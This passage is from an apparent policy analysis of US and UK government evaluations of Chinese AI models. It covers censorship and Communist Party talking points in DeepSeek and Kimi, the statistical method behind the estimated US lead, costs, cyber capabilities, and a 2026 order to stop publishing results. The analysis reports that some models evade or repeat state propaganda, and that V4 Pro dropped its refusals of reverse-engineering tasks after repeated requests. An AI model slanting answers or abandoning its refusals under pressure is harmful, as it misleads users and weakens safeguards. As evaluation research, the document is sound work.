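Part of the gap between Kimi's Chinese and English scores may therefore come from the text available in each language, without anyone at Moonshot intending it. Differences in available text probably don't explain the whole gap between Chinese and American models, since the American models in the September test stayed at 2% to 3%. But the score alone can't separate the effects of deliberate training from those of the text a model happened to be trained on.

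Hartford also complained that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. All 190 questions were about China, so the test couldn't show whether a model was evasive only about its own country's politics or about politics in general. Later academic work used better controls. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) paired 32 questions on subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party with similar questions about other countries. It matched Tiananmen with Kent State, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970, and Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China but not its counterpart. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 questions neutrally.

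At least some Chinese models are more evasive on some subjects than others. This doesn't fully answer Hartford, because a test of American bias would need to check whether American models repeat their own government's misleading claims, and neither CAISI nor this study did so.

Counting refusals instead of talking points can also mislead. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. But some apparent refusals occurred because the model lacked information about the person. In *Model Audit*, which applies a published study's method to newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, so a simple count would make the American model look slightly more censored.

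Refusals may also help to explain Kimi's low score in Arabic. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked in Arabic. The study did not cover Kimi K2 Thinking, but a model that behaved the same way could get a low alignment score in Arabic by often refusing to answer.

CAISI's choice of subjects may also have missed how the models discuss other countries, which might matter more to a business in Estonia, for example, than how they discuss Chinese history. CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the party's messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service found that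 DeepSeek described Estonia's return to independence in 1991 fairly neutrally but became more evasive about recent events. It often said it couldn't answer when asked about a Chinese ambassador's remark in 2023 that former Soviet republics have no effective status in international law.

### In the weights or in the service

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so the censorship it measured could not have come from filters in DeepSeek's service. Ticong concluded that the censorship was "baked into the model".

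Several studies support the view that R1's censorship is in the model itself, not only in a filter on the company's server. *R1dacted* (2025) examined censorship in copies of R1 that run locally, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that it carries over to models distilled from R1 (trained on its outputs). *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in each of two models, R1 and Qwen3, that it associates with alignment with the Chinese government. To measure the pattern's effect, the researchers strengthened and weakened it while the model answered 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tibet and Falun Gong, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 grade the answers.

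Not all Chinese developers train their models this way, or at least such training doesn't always lead to refusals. *R1dacted* also tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on its 10,030 sensitive prompts, and the model clearly refused only 13, mostly about Tiananmen.

A service's filters are easiest to see when they block something harmless. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models with questions about companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" when they were sent through Moonshot's own interface, but answered all 20 when the same requests went through an intermediary. Eight of the refusals concerned the state-owned liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another six concerned Nintendo, whose report has no politically sensitive content. The intermediary passed the requests to Moonshot's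 machines, so the model itself was evidently able to answer.

A filter that detects forbidden subjects in any language may also explain why Reporters Without Borders found less variation between languages than CAISI did. Its report *Controlling information in the age of AI* put more than 100 prompts to the chatbots of DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba and found that answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. CAISI found a large difference between languages in Kimi. Reporters Without Borders tested different models, so the results don't contradict each other. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions in three language versions. It found more propaganda in R1's answers, and the amount varied with the language, as in CAISI's tests.

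One result is hard to reconcile with the view that R1's censorship is in its weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much R1's answers to 100 questions on China differed from those of other, mostly Western models. R1 stood out in all ten categories of question, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither version stood out on American politics. If the weights alone determined the answers, Amazon's copy should have behaved like the original. Amazon may run the model with different instructions or settings, which can change its answers.

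A business that runs its own copy can therefore start with a test of the bare weights, but it still needs to test the model in its own setup. Removing the party's line altogether seems hard. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reported that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance in them.

### The results stop

NIST published the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Its nine benchmarks covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and none tested for censorship. The order to stop publishing came in June, so it can't have caused this first omission.

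CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute limited their July assessment of Kimi K3 to cyber capabilities, and CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 had the same stated subject. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 was broader and included tests of hijacking and jailbreaking. By mid-August, the press had reported that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on content manipulation.

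Khanna relied on those reports in his August letter to Lutnick, which Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published. He argued that CAISI needed to keep studying how Chinese models manipulate content, because the models were improving quickly and the CCP saw them as a way to reach audiences abroad. He asked why officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments, how the Commerce Department would respond to Kimi K3's security problems, and how it would manage the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director.

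Khanna wrote of CAISI's "refusal to publish findings", which assumes that it had findings to publish. CAISI may instead have stopped running the test. Khanna also asked about future testing, and an answer would have shown whether CAISI was still doing the work without publishing it. He asked for a response by 1 September. It is unclear whether Lutnick sent one, but the next assessment, of GLM-5.3, was again about cyber capabilities.

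Khanna also connected the missing results with CAISI's unstable leadership. The timing fits, since Burns lost the post of director in April, shortly before the evaluation of V4 Pro came out without censorship results. Independent researchers have partly filled the gap for V4 Pro. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures how often models go along with requests of the kind used in influence campaigns. V4 Pro's rate was 55 percentage points lower for claims critical of China than for harmless ones, although the critical claims also appear in mainstream Western reporting. The rate for the smaller V4 Flash fell from 96% for harmless claims to 18% for critical ones, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose from 70% to 83%. A filter run by the provider may account for some of the Chinese models' drop. CAISI could have settled this by testing the weights.

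### Possible reasons

NIST's evaluation of V4 Pro doesn't explain why censorship tests are missing, so any explanation has to be inferred from the timing and content of the reports.

A shortage of staff or time is a plausible reason for the missing censorship test of Kimi K3, which CAISI assessed within a week of its release. CAISI could also reach K3 only through a hosted version, so a test might have measured Moonshot's filter instead of the model. A shortage is a less convincing explanation for V4 Pro. CAISI already had the questions and flags in four languages, and it was running V4 Pro's weights itself on cloud-based processors. Somebody would still have had to check the scoring of the answers, and CAISI lost a director that April, but it still ran nine other benchmarks.

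Diplomacy could also have played a part. The US and China held a summit in September 2026, and a finding about censorship is a direct criticism of the Communist Party, while a low mathematics score reflects only on a company. But the timing is weak evidence by itself, because V4 Pro's evaluation came out more than four months before the summit. CAISI also went on publishing other findings that were unwelcome to Chinese developers.

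The move towards cyber risk fits the Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 assessments well, since both have "cyber capabilities" in their titles. It doesn't fit the V4 Pro evaluation, which included competition mathematics and abstract puzzles.

Finally, CAISI may have thought the results were no longer worth featuring. Kimi scored only 7% in English, the language most American users would choose, and even lower in Spanish and Arabic. The hijacking results would be more useful to a secretary who wanted to warn Americans against Chinese models. However, CAISI did publish those weak figures in December, and the drop that *InfoOps Bench* recorded for V4 Pro suggests that a new test could have found something more striking.

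## DeepSeek V4 Pro and the measurement of the US lead

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, and CAISI published its evaluation on 1 May. NIST described V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but about eight months behind the leading American models. Because no benchmark gives a result in months, CAISI had to combine the scores from many tests into one measure of ability, then work out when American models had reached the level V4 Pro showed in April.

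The evaluation of V4 Pro used nine benchmarks in five domains. The table gives the scores in per cent, with the overall ability scores in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
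| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Overall ability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

### One scale for every model

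CAISI did not average the percentages. An average would count a rise from 96% to 99% the same as a rise from 50% to 53%, although the first removes three quarters of a model's errors and the second only 6%. Averages are also misleading when models have taken different tests.

CAISI instead used item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each AI model is a student and each benchmark task is a question. In the simplest version, which CAISI chose, a model has a single ability θ and a task has a single difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

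p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit a large table of successes and failures from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

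The published scores use a scale similar to chess Elo ratings. A difference of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the method. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time.

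Each of the two scores has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is between 420 and 500 points, and the odds differ by a factor of 11 to 18.

The differences in the table are much smaller than this might suggest, because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Suppose a test has ten tasks. Both models always solve four and never solve two, and on each of the other four V4 Pro succeeds 50% of the time and GPT-5.5 93% of the time. V4 Pro then scores 60% and GPT-5.5 77%. The fourteenfold difference in the odds of success applies to each of the four tasks that separate the models, but not to the total score.

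The simple version of the method also assumes that one number can describe a model. V4 Pro fits that assumption poorly because it is close to the best American model in mathematics and far behind it in hacking. The hacking score also depends partly on the method, since V4 Pro attempted only some of the 285 puzzles and CAISI estimated the full score from those.

CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. This stops the benchmarks with the most tasks from dominating the result, but it also makes ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, count as much as three mathematics competitions together. Among the nine benchmarks in the table, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond each carry a fifth of the weight and PortBench a tenth, though the exact weights may differ because the calculation also includes older benchmarks. V4 Pro was furthest behind GPT-5.5 on these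 three, which make up half of the total. Another tester could reasonably choose different weights and would get a different lag.

### From points to months

To measure the US lead in time, CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and fitted a straight line for each country by least squares. It used only models that beat every earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first leading model that worked through a problem at length before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model reaching it.

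NIST reported that the US lead was roughly eight months. Comparing individual models gives about the same answer, since V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The two lines on the chart rise at about the same rate, as tomwong001 noted in *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, so the chart doesn't support the idea that China was catching up.

GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro came out at almost the same time, so if eight months of American progress equals 460 points, American models were gaining about 58 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals only about two weeks of progress, and the choice of tests can easily change the estimated lead by more than that.

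### Two months or eight

According to NIST, DeepSeek's own scores made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which puts the model about three to six months behind the frontier. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats DeepSeek's estimate as broadly consistent with an American lead of seven months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the model felt further behind than DeepSeek admitted.

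CAISI's and DeepSeek's scores agree fairly well on the tests both used. DeepSeek reported 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond and 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, and CAISI measured 90% and 74%. NIST thought differences in set-up probably explained CAISI's lower software score, as in 2025. CAISI's science and mathematics results even support the two-month figure. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics competitions, and was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond.

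However, these tests no longer distinguish well between strong models. PUMaC 2024 has only 55 problems, so one problem is worth almost two percentage points, and every model in the table scored at least 93%. DeepSeek's list also included programming contests in which V4 Pro beat the American models. The lag grows to eight months because CAISI added tests that DeepSeek had not reported.

Two of these were held-out benchmarks. On PortBench, V4 Pro's rewritten programs passed 44% of the hidden checks, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The usual explanation for such a pattern is that a developer has tuned its model to well-known public tests.

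CAISI's table gives only limited support for this explanation. V4 Pro fell from 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on PortBench, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell from 73% to 41%. Unless OpenAI tuned its small model in the same way, PortBench may be harder and better at separating models that look equal on easier tests. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. A weakness at long, difficult tasks would explain these results about as well as tuning.

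According to NIST, CAISI also chose its full set of benchmarks in advance. If so, it could not have run 30 tests and published the nine that looked worst for DeepSeek. The staff could still have chosen tests they expected American models to do well on, and outsiders can't verify that CAISI fixed the list beforehand. One of NIST's charts openly shows only the benchmarks from the set on which V4 Pro lagged, but the eight-month estimate uses the full set.

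Private tests are still open to suspicion. A commenter in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, an online discussion of the evaluation, gave a hostile reading of the results, that American models do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter thought it more likely that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro for public tests, but warned that a tester can bias a comparison by overlooking technical faults more often for some models than for others. A Chinese agency with its own private tests might well reach the opposite conclusion.

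The hostile reading fits PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, but not ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, or the hacking puzzles, which anyone can run on DeepSeek's public weights. PortBench accounts for only about a tenth of the total weight, so excluding it would probably leave most of the gap.

A more technical objection is that held-out tests are not equally secret for all developers. CAISI ran V4 Pro on machines it controlled, so DeepSeek never saw the questions, whereas questions for a closed model go to the company that runs it. NIST acknowledged that a limited number of third parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. DeepSeek had no opportunity to train on them, though there is no evidence that any American developer did so.

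CAISI also gave every model the same token limits in its agent tests, with a maximum of one million weighted tokens for a PortBench task. The weighting counts output tokens in full and input tokens for much less. Equal limits are fair for comparing how well models use a fixed amount of text, but less fair for comparing what an attacker or a business can get for a given sum of money, because users of a cheaper model can afford to run it for longer.

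### The cheaper model

CAISI compared V4 Pro's costs with those of one American model, as it had for V3.1 in 2025. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the two models' costs on tasks both had solved.

V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks compared, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI left out PortBench because the cost method could not handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

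The prices explain part of the result. All are in dollars per million tokens.

| Type of token | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New text that the model reads | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| Text it reads again from temporary storage | 0.0145 | 0.075 |
| Text it writes | 3.48 | 4.50 |

V4 Pro costs more than GPT-5.4 mini for reading new text but much less for rereading text. An agent rereads its earlier work at almost every step, so the price of rereading can determine which model is cheaper overall. If an agent reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads 3 million and writes 50,000, the job costs about 39 cents with V4 Pro and 53 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

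This was the opposite of the 2025 result, in which the American model was cheaper. NIST made the new result one of three key findings, although it was unfavourable to American products. The comparison may even have understated their price disadvantage, because it depends on CAISI's judgement that V4 Pro is only about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini. If V4 Pro were really as good as Opus 4.6, the fair comparison would be with a much more expensive model.

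The evaluation contains no results from hijacking or jailbreaking tests, which produced the most alarming numbers in the 2025 report. A business reading it in May could learn that V4 Pro was cheap and good at mathematics, but not whether giving it access to company email was any safer than giving V3.1 that access. CAISI included V4 among the comparison models when it tested the security of GLM-5.2 in July.

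### The British estimate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag only in hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model of similar strength.

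AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Their difficulty ranged from technically minded beginner to expert, and the models had five attempts at each. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. It occasionally refused, mostly when a task involved taking a program apart to see how it works, but it complied after a few repeated requests.

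The other tests were cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. The lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI tested, better than it fits V4 Pro. V4 Pro lagged by five months on short tasks and more than seven on a long one, which isn't far from CAISI's result.

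AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it did not optimise its set-up for them. AISI found an even larger cost advantage for V4 Pro than CAISI did. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices.

### What counts as catching up

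Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. Like CAISI, it combines many benchmarks into one score. It measured the gap for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day.

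Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient because uncertainty in the scores favours the model that is behind. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

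The measured lag also depends on which American model an analyst counts from. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explained that models rarely have identical scores, so an analyst has to count from the American model just below the Chinese one, count from the one just above it, or fit trend lines. Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November. Kimi K2.6's lag was therefore eight months counting from GPT-5, but only five counting from Gemini 3 Pro.

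Epoch AI's data included no score for V4 Pro, so its four-month estimate and CAISI's eight-month estimate don't describe the same model. Epoch said its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers may hold back their best models. The first of these reasons is support from outside the government for CAISI's use of private tests. In a separate comparison by country, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

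Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla based its estimate on data about the length of tasks that models can complete. It campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

People who rely on public rankings tend to see an even smaller gap. Stanford's AI Index suggested that the American advantage had largely disappeared, while David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, put it at six to nine months in June, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. A small percentage gap is compatible with a lag of many months.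 V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on every mathematics test but 460 points behind overall.

Rankings can also contradict each other. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). In the same week, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

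### The latest figures

CAISI's own estimate of the US lead was lower by the summer. In July it found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. But CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 did not include ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro had done worst, so the change of tests may explain part of the drop.

The more recent estimates concern hacking. In October, Barry estimated for Epoch that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

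The latest estimate, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), is that the lag of four to seven months has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences, and neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 represented the closed frontier in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October and published the weights in November, so the lag was about four months for users of the service and five for people who wanted their own copy.

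## The June 2026 order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Less than six weeks earlier, CAISI had published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The instruction came out of a dispute within the Trump administration over which agency should test advanced models. An American model had set off the dispute.

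### Commerce against the cyber director

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. The company did not release it to the public. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, Anthropic shared Mythos with 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software, and the White House opposed a plan to add 70 more. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws. Attackers can use such flaws as easily as defenders can fix them. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which does the government's hacking and codebreaking, was testing Mythos by May.

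The alarm gave an opportunity to the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that Congress created in 2021 to oversee the government's response to new cyber threats. Its director, Sean Cairncross, had held private-sector and political jobs and had no background in cybersecurity, according to Lawfare. In late April, his office met with technology companies and trade groups. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

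The office then proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US spy agencies. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon. One person called the dispute a "knife fight", according to Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*.

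Commerce's point about cooperation applies only to American developers, who decide whether to hand over an unreleased model. Any agency can download DeepSeek's weights without the company's cooperation. Commerce's point about other countries matters more for the Chinese models, because foreign readers could more easily dismiss a report on DeepSeek from a spy agency than one from a measurement agency.

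On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, adding to its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website by 11 May. The Next Web wrote that CAISI's staff were told to remove it but were not told why. In August, Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* for CNN reported that the White House had requested the deletion because the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order. The White House was therefore already controlling what CAISI told the public a month before the halt, though the deleted page contained no test results.

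President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing a few hours beforehand. The draft gave the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, according to CyberScoop. On 1 June, Trump settled on a compromise at a meeting with Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to a Washington Post story that Jewish World Review reposted. The order he signed the next day was largely the same as the draft but gave agencies 30 days instead of 90.

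### Executive Order 14409

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three departments in charge of testing advanced models: the Treasury; the Department of Defense (which the order calls the Department of War), through the NSA's director; and the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They have to consult several others, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI.

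The three departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a system that works as follows:

1. The agencies run a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. They set a threshold on those tests, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help to choose those partners.

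The order gives no number for the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. In effect, a model is covered if it scores above a threshold the agencies set, on tests that outsiders can't see.

Developers can decline to take part in the last two steps but, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, not in the benchmarking, and they may never learn the results. The agencies are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The AI Action Plan also qualifies its instruction to publish with "as appropriate", but the executive order doesn't provide for telling the public anything.

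Immediately after the clause on sharing, the order states that "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. Senator Ted Budd took this to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share an assessment. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* took it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The wording supports eWeek's reading, because the order uses "determine" for the threshold and for whether a model meets it, but never for sharing. On that reading, the agencies jointly decide whether to share an assessment. The difference may be small in practice, since the NSA helps to run the process and could object to releasing its own classified results.

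Only the classified benchmarking part of this system suits Chinese open-weight models. It isn't limited to American models, so the NSA could test a new DeepSeek model as soon as it was released. The other part, the 30-day preview, depends on the developer's cooperation, and the US government normally gets a Chinese model when everyone else does.

The order also doesn't require CAISI to stop publishing. The classified process covers cyber capabilities, but not most of what CAISI had reported about Chinese models, such as their cost, their mathematics scores and how often they repeat party talking points. CAISI kept its June 2025 duties, which include leading "unclassified evaluations". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the order largely as an extension of existing testing to more agencies. Some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal that the order gave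 a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

### The instruction and its scope

According to the Journal's unnamed sources, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Cairncross as one of those officials. At the time, concern was growing that advanced models, including Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but her statement did not confirm or explain the pause.

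The administration doesn't appear to have published the order, so its scope has to be inferred from press reports. According to those reports, the order stopped CAISI from releasing results but didn't classify them. The reports don't distinguish between American and Chinese models, so taken literally, the order covered both.

In practice, the order mainly affected evaluations of Chinese models. The Congressional Research Service found that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. By contrast, CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models included scores, charts and an account of the methods. The reported concern fits those evaluations poorly, because in the latest one V4 Pro was much less capable of hacking than GPT-5.5, an American model already on sale.

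Gold described a broader restriction that barred CAISI from communicating with the public and from attending meetings between agencies. This is hard to reconcile with the Journal's account and with Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), which reported on 18 June that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington. The restrictions may have changed from week to week.

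### Whether the halt ended

CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July, followed by assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, apparently without any announcement that the pause had ended. The pause was supposed to last while the administration carried out the executive order, but the White House did not declare the voluntary framework final until 3 August (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already out by then, so the end of the pause can't explain why they were published.

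Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models or let the halt lapse without announcing it. An exception seems more likely, because all three assessments were of Chinese models and the Associated Press was still reporting in November that the office had "stopped publishing its research" (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). The GLM-5.3 assessment had appeared in September, so that description is too broad, but it would be roughly right for American models.

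A shift of power within the administration could also have helped CAISI. The Journal had described the executive order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross. Axios reported that by 18 June the two were clashing, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was back in favour after imposing export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its public version, Fable. Lutnick's department publishes CAISI's work, but none of these reports connects his return to favour with the July assessments.

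The framework remained secret. In September, the government gave 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a non-profit that had sued for them, but these revealed little of the framework's contents, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In early November, Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework restricts what CAISI may publish.

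### "More than 40" evaluations

Some accounts greatly overstated how much CAISI had published before the halt. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) credited it with "a public track record of more than forty evaluations". The same number appears in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement that the White House had removed in May. But NIST had written that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", including some on unreleased models, whose results are very unlikely to have been public.

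"Such evaluations" refers to testing under agreements with developers, so the 40 evaluations may not include those of DeepSeek and Kimi, for which CAISI had no agreement. CAISI had published only three assessments of Chinese models by 9 June, so the halt interrupted a short series of public reports. Most of the office's testing had never been public.

### What secrecy would protect

The administration has not publicly argued for the halt. Officials are reportedly concerned about misuse, which may mean they fear that published results could guide attackers. They might also want to protect their test methods or conceal what US agencies can do. How good these reasons are depends on whether the model is a closed American one or a Chinese one that anyone can download.

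If CAISI finds a prompt that makes an American closed model write working ransomware, publishing it at once would help criminals. CAISI can instead tell the developer privately, wait for a fix that protects every user, and then publish. This justifies a delay of perhaps a few weeks. The case for withholding results is stronger for unreleased models, which developers often give CAISI with the safeguards reduced or removed. A detailed account of what such a model can do would show foreign spies which weights are most worth stealing.

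Waiting to publish achieves much less with a Chinese open-weight model, because the developer can release a safer version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Attackers can also download the weights and run public hacking tests themselves. A published ranking might save an unskilled criminal some work, but the UK AI Security Institute and private testers publish similar comparisons. Withholding CAISI's results would mostly keep them from people without the time or skill to test models, a group that includes far more businesses than serious attackers.

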